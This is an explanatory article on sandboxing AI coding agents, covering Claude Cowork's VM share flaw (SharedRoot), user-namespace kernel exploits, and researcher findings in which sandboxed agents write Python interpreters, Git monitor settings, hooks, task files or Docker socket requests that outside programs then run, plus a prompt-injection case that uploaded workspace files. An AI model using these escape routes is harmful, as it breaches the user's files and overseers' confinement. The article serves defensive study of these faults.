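Docker applies its default seccomp profile without needing a flag. Some tools compile and run a test program in `/tmp`, so Ana may have to remove `noexec`, which blocks running programs there. The `--user` line also has to match the ID mapping. Under rootless Docker, user 1000 in the container maps to an unused ID on the host instead of Ana's, so the tests can't write to her project. She should leave the line out in that case, because the container's root already maps to her ID.

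This container confines `make test` but not the agent program that started it, whose file tools still open paths on the host. If Ana runs the agent inside the container too, `--network none` stops it from reaching its model. Anthropic's version solves this by mounting a socket that leads to a proxy on the host, which can also add the login details so that the agent never holds them.

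## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine, a shared disk and user namespaces

Unlike a container, a virtual machine runs its own kernel. Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work such as reports and spreadsheets. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reached files all over a Mac from inside Cowork's virtual machine. They didn't have to break the hypervisor, because Cowork had attached the Mac's whole disk to the virtual machine.

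### A separate kernel and a shared folder

The system inside a virtual machine is the *guest*, and the computer it runs on is the *host*. The hypervisor gives the guest its own memory, virtual processors and a virtual disk, which is usually one large file on the host. When a command in the guest calls `open`, the guest kernel looks for the path on that virtual disk, which doesn't contain Ana's photos. gVisor also adds a second kernel but runs it as an ordinary process, whereas a virtual machine uses the processor's support for keeping systems apart.

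An agent needs some of the host's files, so most such products add a file-sharing service. VirtioFS is a common design. Suppose Ana, on a Mac, shares `/Users/ana/shop`. When a command in the guest opens `notes/todo.txt` in that folder, the guest kernel sends a request to the sharing service on the host, which opens the real file and returns its contents. The service can refuse any request from the guest kernel for a file outside the shared folder.

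The guest kernel normally follows symbolic links itself. If `assets` in the project is a link to `/Users/ana/photos`, the service returns that path as text, and the guest kernel looks it up in the guest's own file tree, where it doesn't exist. But a program on the host that opens `assets/cat.jpg` gets the photo.

The numbers that identify a file can also change when the host shares it with the guest. The sharing service documented in Docs.rs' *virtiofsd 1.14.0* passes the host's inode numbers to the guest. Two files on different disks can have the same inode number, so by default the service reports a separate device number for each filesystem in the share. A file tool in the guest that recognises a protected path by its device and inode numbers depends on that setting.

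The security company Calif points out that the usual security model for virtual machines assumes an attacker already has administrator privileges in the guest. Calif used Claude to find a flaw in QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, that let guest code run on the host. Hypervisors do have bugs, but a well-configured one should give the guest's administrator no more access to the host than an ordinary guest user has.

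### A fixed boundary for office workers

Claude Code's permission prompts are designed for developers who can read shell commands. Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to be able to read them, and gives the example of a `find` command that deletes every temporary file below a folder. Anthropic argues that the boundary should be absolute and always on if the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions.

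In the first version, the whole agent program ran inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's May 2026 account, the only parts of the host visible to it were two mounted folders, the user's selected workspace and a `.claude` folder. Login credentials stayed in the host's keychain. No program outside the virtual machine had the authority to run a command unconfined, the way Claude Code can.

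Under this arrangement, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent program onto the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some have to connect to databases and other programs there. Anthropic considers the security impact minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs.

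That describes shell commands, but the file tools also moved to the host. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a local session reads and writes files in connected folders directly on the device, under a permission system in the application. Those tools are again limited by a path check, so the limit is advisory. Anthropic warns that such a check must resolve symbolic links before it validates the path. Otherwise a file tool on the host could follow `assets` to Ana's photos.

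Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third mode helps protect files from a careless clean-up, but an agent that can write to a file can still empty it. Companies can also restrict which folders their staff connect. In documentation for an edition of the desktop app that runs on third-party platforms, Anthropic advises administrators to list work folders instead of the home folder. Claude can read every listed folder, even one marked read-only.

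The virtual machine also doesn't protect the connected folder from misuse. In one case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to the API's address to work. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

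### SharedRoot

Accomplish AI named its finding SharedRoot. Oren Yomtov, its principal security researcher, told The Hacker News that the team connected one folder to a fresh session and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder without a permission prompt.

Cowork gave each session its own unprivileged user in the guest, restricted by a seccomp filter. But the host shared its entire disk with the guest, and a service running as the guest's administrator gave each session access to the folders its user had connected:

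```
host shares:             /                 (read and write)
guest administrator:     can open all of it
session user:            can open /Users/ana/shop
```

A plausible reason for this layout is that connecting another folder takes only a new mount in the guest if the disk is already there.

Only the guest kernel kept the session user away from the rest of the disk. The researchers used a known bug in that kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to become the guest's administrator. The agent could then read and change anything Ana's account could reach on the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

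Anthropic's statement that nothing else on the host was visible is true of what the session user saw, but the guest's administrator could open more. Anthropic also wrote in that account that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms sat outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained administrator powers. It kept the other four minimal because it relied on the outer two for the remaining protection. Accomplish AI found that the host's share let all files through, so file isolation depended mostly on the mechanisms inside the guest.

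The repairs differ in what a successful attack on the guest kernel would still gain. For Ana's unconnected photo folder:

| What the host shares | Session user | Guest administrator |
|---|---|---|
| whole disk, read and write | no access | can read and change the photos |
| whole disk, read-only | no access | can read the photos |
| connected folders only | no access | no access |

Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the whole-disk share read-only. The host has to apply both the read-only setting and Cowork's mount modes, because an administrator in the guest can usually undo settings made there.

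Accomplish AI also suggests making it harder to gain root access inside the guest by tightening the seccomp filter, disabling automatic loading of kernel modules, and denying user namespaces to ordinary users. Yomtov argues that patching alone can't keep up, because similar bugs regularly appear in the same part of Linux and a guest image always lags behind the fixes. This is a good reason to narrow the share first, since that also protects against bugs nobody has found yet.

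### Anthropic's response

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix, according to The Hacker News, though the same article mentions users affected before a patch. New versions of Cowork now run sessions in the cloud by default. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* dates the disclosure to 23 July 2026 and notes that people who chose local sessions remained exposed unless they hardened the configuration themselves.

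Accomplish AI's own figure for affected users is about 500,000. It covers people running local sessions on macOS, whether or not anyone attacked them.

Anthropic had begun the move to the cloud before the disclosure. Its *Release notes* (2026) announced remote sessions on 7 July, starting with the Max plan, and presented them as a way to continue work after the user closes the laptop. Public criticism therefore didn't prompt the change, although a private report might have influenced it.

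Anthropic has since restricted local execution further. On its Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026 still run locally, though other existing desktop deployments can continue to use local execution. Anthropic's architecture overview describes the local virtual machine as isolated by the hypervisor but doesn't mention SharedRoot or how much of the disk the guest receives, so organisations that still use local sessions can't assume from it that the share has become smaller.

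A cloud session has no shared disk through which the agent could reach the user's files. When it needs a local file, it requests it through the desktop app, which checks each request and allows access only to connected folders. Protection of the user's other files therefore depends on that check. Anthropic's servers process any file the agent opens.

Anthropic had already rejected a different report about Cowork on Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a chain of faults that let an attacker run commands as administrator inside the sandbox and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host. Rapid7 (2026) lists another flaw with that precondition, in which Cowork didn't verify the contents of the guest's disk image when using them, so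 a program on the Mac could alter what later sessions started from. Anthropic's objection is reasonable where the attacker could already read the user's files directly, but it doesn't apply to SharedRoot, which began inside the virtual machine.

### How user namespaces exposed the bug

The faulty code in the guest kernel edits network packets, and normally only an administrator can configure it. The session user created a user namespace and a network namespace, which gave it `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, the capability for managing networks, inside the new network namespace. Accomplish AI co-founder Or Hiltch told The Hacker News that the namespaces gave an ordinary user the privilege the exploit needed, but weren't the exploit itself.

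The capability is valid only inside the namespace, but the operations it permits run code in the kernel shared by every process in the guest. If that code writes to the wrong place in memory, the damage isn't confined to the private network.

Linux has allowed ordinary users to create user namespaces since February 2013. An advisory by the security company Qualys, which Openwall published in March 2025, quotes the kernel-hardening project grsecurity as saying that this gave ordinary users access to many interfaces that had received little security scrutiny, and that more keep becoming available.

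Sandbox builders also have a strong case for user namespaces. Ubuntu acknowledges in its specification that these namespaces reduce the need for setuid programs and let applications build more secure sandboxes. Debian installed the sandboxing tool bubblewrap as a setuid program until 2021.

A namespace sandbox protects Ana's files from an ordinary command, but user namespaces give a hostile command more kernel code to attack. The sandbox is probably still worth using on a developer's laptop, where accidental deletions and stolen credentials are more likely than a kernel attack.

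### Ubuntu's restriction

Ubuntu restricted the feature but tried to keep it available to programs that need it. In 2023, it announced the restriction as an option users could turn on in release 23.10, describing the design as a balance between security and usability. Release 24.04 turned it on by default. The restriction relies on AppArmor, a Linux security system that uses profiles to limit what individual programs may do.

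Ubuntu's restriction lets a program without its own profile create a user namespace but gives it no capabilities inside, according to release notes reproduced by Openwall. Without capabilities, Bubblewrap can't mount anything, so it can't build its file tree. Ubuntu supplied profiles for programs that build their own sandboxes, including Google Chrome and Discord.

Ubuntu did not plan to exempt bubblewrap from its user namespace restriction in 24.04. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that `bwrap` will start any program inside a new user namespace, so if it were exempt, malicious software could launch itself through `bwrap` and gain the powers that the restriction withholds.

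An administrator who adds a broad exception to make Claude Code's sandbox work therefore reopens the route for every program on the machine. A narrower profile can let `bwrap` finish its setup and then deny capabilities to the command it starts.

*Qualys TRU Discovers Three Bypasses of Ubuntu Unprivileged User Namespace Restrictions* (Abbasi, 2025) describes three ways for a local user to get around Ubuntu's restriction and create a namespace with full capabilities. Qualys reported them to Ubuntu on 15 January 2025 and published them in March. To take over the machine, an attacker would still need to exploit a kernel bug. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes the feature as a hardening measure and notes that attackers have repeatedly used unprivileged namespaces to exploit the kernel. The restriction makes such attacks harder, but an agent's commands still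 need to be confined by other means.

Cowork's guest may not have had the restriction. *Linux Container Environment Report*, a machine-generated description of the guest that simonw (2026) posted in January, listed Ubuntu 22.04, which predates the restriction. Anthropic may have changed the image by July.

The dispute over user namespaces is easier to settle inside an agent's virtual machine than on a general desktop. Whoever builds the virtual machine chooses its programs, and can deny user namespaces to the session user if none of those programs needs them. On Ana's Linux laptop, `bwrap` needs a user namespace during set-up, but `make test` seldom needs another. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option stops the sandboxed command from creating more.

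### SideKernel

Several tools can run Claude Code in a virtual machine on a Mac. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents one built at Georgia Tech around a *microVM*, a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel and few devices. Its threat model assumes that the agent is an adversary with full powers inside the virtual machine, and Cowork's shared disk was not secure under that assumption.

When Ana types `sidekernel` in her project directory, SideKernel starts a temporary Linux guest on Apple's Virtualization framework and shares that directory with it through VirtioFS. The agent can read, change or destroy anything there. If the agent needs another file, it runs a command in the guest to request access, and Ana approves or refuses in a window on the Mac. Starting SideKernel from her home directory would share far more than she probably intends.

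A proxy on the host adds Claude's login details to requests, so they don't stay in the guest. Another command blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's API, and restoring the connection requires approval on the host. This restriction leaves open the address that attackers used to get files out of Cowork, so its safety depends on how the proxy handles a request carrying someone else's key.

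Users can install packages and type `save` to keep them for later sessions. Because `save` runs inside the guest, a compromised agent could presumably use it to preserve a harmful change for the next session.

Prasakis, who built SideKernel, compared it with four similar tools on 23 yes-or-no tests of convenience, covering features suggested by a survey of users. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, and SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12 each. In one test, none of the tools notified programs in the guest when somebody edited a shared file on the Mac, so a development server that waits for such notifications wouldn't reload. Another test confirmed that a link to a file inside the shared folder worked, but didn't try a link leading out of the folder.

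The comparison didn't measure start-up time, memory use or file access speed, so SideKernel's overhead is unknown. Nobody has formally reviewed its security either. It supports only Claude Code. Its guest runs Linux, so it is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications.

### How many people use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68 users, 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Among the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

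Prasakis recruited respondents from a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech forums and chat channels. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The survey's wording may have lowered the figure. Seven respondents who said they had never used a sandbox also said the one built into their agent was sufficient. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the total to 33 of 68, or 49%. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user enables it, and the survey didn't record whether anyone had.

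Of the 33 current and former users, 8 complained of having to set everything up again, 8 had trouble with network connections, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

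## The July 2026 Pillar findings: files written inside the sandbox and run outside it

Most of the sandboxes described so far leave the workspace writable, because the agent's work has to end up there. Programs outside the sandbox then read the files the agent writes, and some run what they find. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Pillar published seven findings about Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, a code editor from Google with a built-in agent. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that the agent almost never had to break the sandbox directly, because it only had to write or reach something that a trusted program outside would act on.

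| Product | What the agent wrote or reached | What acted on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | a Python interpreter in the project | the editor's Python extension | fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a directory not named `.git` | the editor's Git extension | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | a hook in a Claude Code settings file | Cursor's own hook system | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | Git settings, through a trusted `git show` | a later `git diff` | fixed in 0.95.0 |
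| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | the Docker socket | the Docker service | Cursor fixed it; the other two did not treat it as a vulnerability |
| Antigravity | a task file in the project | the editor's task runner | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | system services that the sandbox profile left open | the macOS service that opens applications | Google lowered the severity |

A write limit can work correctly and still not contain a command. Suppose `make test` may write only in Ana's workspace, and it adds a line to a settings file there. The kernel allows the write because the file is in the workspace. Later, Ana's editor reads the file and starts the program named in that line. The program runs with Ana's full access, as the editor does. A sandbox's limits apply to a process and its children, but not to a program that later reads the files they wrote.

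Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that Cymulate, the company behind the MCP filesystem server findings, described a similar method earlier in the year, before Pillar's report.

### A Python interpreter found in the project

Python programmers usually give each project a *virtual environment*, a directory with its own interpreter and libraries. Cursor comes with an extension that looks for these environments and runs each interpreter to learn its version and location, as Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains. In outline:

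```
when the user opens a project:
    for each directory up to two levels down:
        if it looks like a virtual environment:
            run its interpreter to ask for the version
```

The last line runs outside the sandbox, but a sandboxed agent can write the interpreter. Agents often do this for a good reason, when they create a virtual environment to run a project's tests. If a prompt injection gets the agent to replace the interpreter with another program, the extension runs that program with the user's access.

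Denying writes to directories with the usual names, `.venv`, `venv` and `env`, doesn't fix the problem, because the extension recognises an environment by the files in it, whatever the directory is called. In Lisichkin's tests, the extension ran programs from directories called `data_cache` and `build_output`.

Lisichkin suggests either turning off the automatic search or preventing sandboxed commands from creating or changing a virtual environment's files. The first seems better, since the second would stop an agent from setting up a Python project. The extension could also ask the user before running an interpreter it hasn't seen.

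### A Git setting that names a program

By default, Git searches the whole project for changed files each time a developer runs `git status`, which is slow if there are millions of files, according to GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022). A repository's settings can name a helper program, called a *file-system monitor*, which Git runs during ordinary commands to find out what has changed.

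Cursor's developers knew that these settings were dangerous, and the macOS sandbox profile denied writes to any path ending in `/.git/config`. But a repository can keep its data under another name and leave only a small file called `.git` that points there:

```
plans/.git            a text file containing "gitdir: store"
plans/store/config    the settings that Git reads
```

The second path doesn't match the rule, so a sandboxed command could write to it. Cursor's Git extension, which runs outside the sandbox, watches for new repositories and runs `git status` when it finds one. Cohen (2026) points out in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that the user never has to approve this step, because scanning repositories is normal editor behaviour.

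Cohen proposes two fixes. First, the sandbox should follow the pointer and protect the directory it points to. Second, the extension should turn off the monitor while it examines a new repository or, preferably, ask the user before trusting the repository. Turning off the monitor is more robust because it works wherever the settings are stored.

Results from other researchers support this. On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight findings in seven coding agents that all relied on the same Git setting, and four were still unpatched at the time. Grith, a vendor's blog, reported a test on Git 2.43.0 in which a widely cited protection from 2022 did not stop the program named in the setting from running. Blanking the setting for each Git command did stop it, and Claude Code now does this. Other Git settings, such as those for filters and comparison tools, can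 also name programs, so a coding agent has to deal with each of them.

### Project settings as executable content

Cursor can also read hooks written for Claude Code. Before version 3.0.0, it accepted them from a settings file in the workspace and ran their commands when the agent finished its turn, without asking the user. This flaw, CVE-2026-48124, has a severity score of 8.5. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, argues that it is easy to assume, wrongly, that supporting another product's format is harmless. The fix is either to ask for the user's approval, showing both the command and the file it came from, or to run hooks under the same sandbox as the agent's other commands.

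Antigravity's file tools refused to change `.git` and several sensitive files in `.vscode`, the directory for editor settings. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the protected files did not include the one that defines tasks. A task can start automatically when somebody opens the project, so the agent could write one that would run when the user restarted the editor.

A cloned project can also already contain harmful settings, such as the hooks that Check Point Research found Claude Code running without confirmation. In December 2025, *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI* (Mill and Vanunu, 2025) reported that a project's own configuration could similarly make Codex run commands.

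Asking the user to review a hook helps, but the review may not cover everything that runs. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex 0.143.0 showed the user the exact definition of a hook but not the contents of any file it referred to. If the definition is "run `tidy.sh`", anyone who can edit `tidy.sh` after the user approves the hook can change what it does. In the same tests, a project's settings changed where Claude Code 2.1.185 looked for programs, so it ran a file named `git` from the project instead of the installed Git before the user made a first request.

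### A profile that allows by default and a command trusted by name

The other Antigravity finding concerns its macOS sandbox, which used an allow-by-default Seatbelt profile. The profile let commands contact Launch Services, the macOS service that opens applications. A program that Launch Services starts is not a child of the sandboxed command, so it doesn't inherit the sandbox. As a safeguard, macOS marks files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services refuses to run a marked file. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that a command could avoid the mark by using operations the profile didn't deny.

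Blocking those operations would close only this route. A deny-by-default profile is safer, but it may take days to find out which system services ordinary tools need.

The fault in Codex was that it ran a list of trusted commands without approval and outside the sandbox. One was `git show`, which displays a past change but has an option that writes to a file. The agent could use it to write Git settings that named a program for comparing files, and the next `git diff` would run that program. The sandbox normally keeps a project's `.git` directory read-only, but that protection didn't apply to `git show` because it ran outside the sandbox.

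According to Fogel's *GitPwned* (2026), the company screening reports for OpenAI could not at first reproduce the fault, because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the test should be what happens when it complies. OpenAI scored the fault 8.6 and fixed it on 4 February 2026, four weeks after the report.

Fogel suggests checking a command's options as well as its name, or removing Git from the list. OpenAI's documentation now lists Git options that write output or override settings as needing approval under the `untrusted` policy. A simpler safeguard would be to run trusted commands inside the sandbox too, still without a prompt, since a command that only displays information needs no write access.

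### The Docker socket

The `docker` command sends requests through a Unix socket to a background service, which creates the containers and mounts whatever directories the requests name. iximiuz Labs explains that, by default, anyone who can reach the socket can use every Docker command.

Docker Desktop, the usual version on a Mac, also shares the user's home directory with the virtual machine in which containers run. If a sandboxed command can reach the socket, it can get the service to do what the sandbox forbids:

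```
sandboxed command       may write only in /Users/ana/shop
       |
       |  request through the Docker socket
       v
Docker service          may write anywhere in /Users/ana
```

The kernel checks the command's own file operations, but the service is a separate process with its own access. A deny-by-default profile doesn't help if it leaves the socket reachable. Lisichkin sent nearly the same finding to three vendors (*One Docker socket to rule them all*, 2026). In each product, the attack worked only if the user had turned on network access, because macOS treats connecting to the socket as a network operation.

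Cursor rated the finding as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report and agreed that the behaviour was unintended, but classed the finding as informational because it depended on the user's configuration. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Cohen and colleagues mark the whole finding as fixed, but Lisichkin describes a fix only in Cursor.

OpenAI also argued that Codex's network proxy blocks Unix sockets unless the user allows them. According to its May 2026 documentation, however, the proxy is off by default, and commands with network access but no proxy can connect out without restriction. Anyone who gives Codex network access therefore needs to turn on the proxy too to get this protection.

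Anthropic similarly warns that allowing access to the Docker socket in Claude Code effectively gives a command access to the host. An agent that needs Docker is safer in a virtual machine with its own Docker service, because that service can reach only the files shared with the virtual machine.

### Protected paths in Claude Code and Codex

The main defence against harmful settings files is to make them protected paths. NVIDIA's security team lists blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are, among its mandatory controls. Claude Code and Codex both do this in the sandbox, but they protect different files:

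| Matter | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own settings | settings files, hooks, skills and similar content in `.claude`, and the list of MCP servers | `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Git settings | `hooks` and `config` in `.git` | everything in `.git` |
| Git data under another name | files that would turn the workspace itself into a Git directory | the directory that a `.git` file points to |
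| Editor settings | `.vscode` and `.idea` | none listed |
| Shell start-up files in the workspace | protected | none listed |

Codex's rule for `.git` is simpler and covers any dangerous file there, including ones that OpenAI hasn't thought of. But Git records each commit in that directory, so the agent can't commit its work from inside the sandbox. Claude Code allows commits, so it has to rely on a list of dangerous files.

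Neither documented list includes the other product's settings. If Ana uses both agents on one project, a sandboxed Codex command might be able to write a hook that Claude Code later runs, much as Cursor ran hooks from a Claude Code file.

Protected paths can also block ordinary work. If a project stores shared Claude Code settings in Git, switching to a branch with a different version fails inside the sandbox, because Git can't replace the file. Anthropic advises the user to run the Git command in another terminal or approve a retry outside the sandbox. Users can't exempt a single protected path, so the only other option is to turn off all the sandbox's file limits.

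### Missing files, Git pointers and renamed directories

A rule that protects an existing file may not protect one that doesn't exist yet. Codex protected a project's `.codex` directory only if it already existed, so a command could create the directory and put settings in it, although it could not have changed them afterwards.

OpenAI fixed this in March 2026. On macOS, the profile now denies writes to the directory's own path as well as to everything below it. On Linux, Codex mounts `/dev/null` over the first missing part of the path, so a command can't create a directory there. Claude Code uses an empty placeholder file for the same purpose. OpenAI limited its change to `.codex`, and according to the May documentation, `.agents` is protected only if it exists.

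Git directories under other names cause a similar problem. If a `.git` file at the top of the workspace points to another directory, Codex protects that directory. Claude Code handles a different case, the *bare repository*, in which Git's data sits directly in a directory rather than in a `.git` subdirectory. Git recognises a bare repository by its contents, including entries named `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`. Claude Code blocks writes to those names at the top of the workspace and, on Linux, deletes them if they appear while a command is running. It also blocks the creation of a file named `config` there, which could surprise a developer whose project needs one.

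As described, these rules cover the top of the workspace in both products. A command may still be able to create a new repository in a subdirectory, as in Cursor's `plans` example, so the programs that run Git outside the sandbox also need to ignore dangerous settings.

The renaming fault that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found on macOS gets past a rule without writing to the protected file. Suppose Ana's profile protects one file in a directory that doesn't exist yet:

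```
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
(deny file-write* (literal "/Users/ana/shop/plans/final.txt"))
```

A command that can't write `plans/final.txt` can instead write `drafts/final.txt`, which no rule protects, and then rename `drafts` to `plans`. The profile allows the rename because it protects only the file, not the directory that contains it. The protected path then has content that the agent chose.

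To prevent this, the profile has to protect the directory's name too:

```
(deny file-write* (literal "/Users/ana/shop/plans"))
```

The command can no longer create `plans`, rename it or move another directory into its place. Because this rule is `literal` too, other files in an existing `plans` directory stay writable. If the protected file is several levels down, each directory between it and the top of the workspace needs such a rule. OpenAI's March change protects the `.codex` directory itself, so it should also block this kind of rename there.

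### Whether a list can be complete

The lists have grown mostly in response to reports. Before version 2.5, nothing stopped Cursor's agent from writing Git hooks, according to PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks*. Later reports added Git directories with other names, Claude Code hooks and virtual environments. In July 2026, Mindgard described a fault in which Cursor on Windows ran a file named `git.exe`, which isn't a settings file, if there was one at the top of a project.

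A list can cover the programs that a particular editor starts automatically if the agent program's developers know all of them. But users install their own extensions, and each may run something those developers have never seen.

A list of protected paths can't cover every file in a project that somebody will eventually run, because that includes the source code. Ana wants the agent to edit her build file and tests, and she will later run them in her own terminal. If the sandbox protected every file that could affect a program outside it, the agent could do hardly any work. Protected paths are still useful because they cover files that can take effect before Ana has a chance to review the changes.

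Lisichkin also argues that even a list of permitted paths would not solve the problem, because it controls only what the agent writes, and that the lasting fix is for editors to stop running settings that an agent wrote. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent, and asking for explicit approval when an agent changes anything that starts programs automatically.

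### A disposable copy and a wider sandbox

Ana can also let the agent work on a disposable copy of the project, in a container or virtual machine that her editor never opens. When the agent finishes, a command inside the sandbox writes the changes to a patch, a text file that lists the lines added and removed. She reads the patch, applies it to the real project and deletes the copy.

If Ana runs `git status` in the copy from outside the sandbox, Git may start a program named in the copy's settings, so she should read the patch as plain text. A patch doesn't include a repository's private Git settings, but it may contain a task file or a hook. Copying the whole directory back would also copy those settings.

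Codex's cloud version similarly keeps the agent's working files off the user's machine. OpenAI runs the agent in a container it manages and removes the configured secrets before the agent starts.

Reviewing the patch is an advisory limit, but a tool could make the review easier by listing changes to settings, hooks and build files separately. Ana could also run the new tests inside the sandbox before accepting any of the patch.

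Another option is to put the editor's helpers in the same sandbox as the agent. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole editor, along with its hooks, MCP start-up scripts and other tools, and running them as a separate user where possible. If the Python extension runs in the agent's container, a substituted interpreter gains no access that the agent lacked. The sandbox enforces this limit without anyone having to list the dangerous files.

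VS Code's Dev Containers are a practical way to do this, because most extensions that work on project files run inside the container. OpenAI provides an example for Codex that includes a firewall. Anything harmful that the agent leaves in the container can affect the next session. Rebuilding the container regularly limits this, and NVIDIA advises against letting code and secrets build up in a sandbox.

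### The vendors' case and Pillar's reply

Google praised the quality of the research and accepted both Antigravity findings as valid, but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either finding.

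According to The Next Web's summary, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Developers clone unfamiliar projects all the time and ask agents to read the documentation.

Google's argument is stronger for the Seatbelt finding. That attack worked only if Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is on by default, was turned off and commands could run without approval. Pillar has the better case on the task-file attack, which worked with Secure Mode on and needed only a successful injection and an editor restart.

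Other vendors have also relied on the user's decision to trust a project. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reported that Forever Security's researchers had read private files through the browsers built into Claude Desktop and VS Code, and that Anthropic and Microsoft had declined their reports. Both companies cited the prompt that asks whether to trust a project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever answered that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts. Anthropic did accept a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's.

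A trust prompt is reasonable for settings already in a project, since a careful user can inspect them first. It works less well against the attacks Pillar found, because the user answers it before the agent has written anything. The editor then also trusts files the agent writes later when it follows an injected instruction.

Pillar has a commercial interest in how people respond to its findings. It sells a product that records which files an agent wrote and which unsandboxed programs then read or ran them, and its report includes questions for buyers to ask vendors. In November 2026, it announced that Vanta would acquire it. The vendors' fixes and the separate Manifold findings are good evidence that the faults were real. The case for monitoring is weaker, because a record of a program running outside the sandbox helps an investigation but doesn't stop the program.
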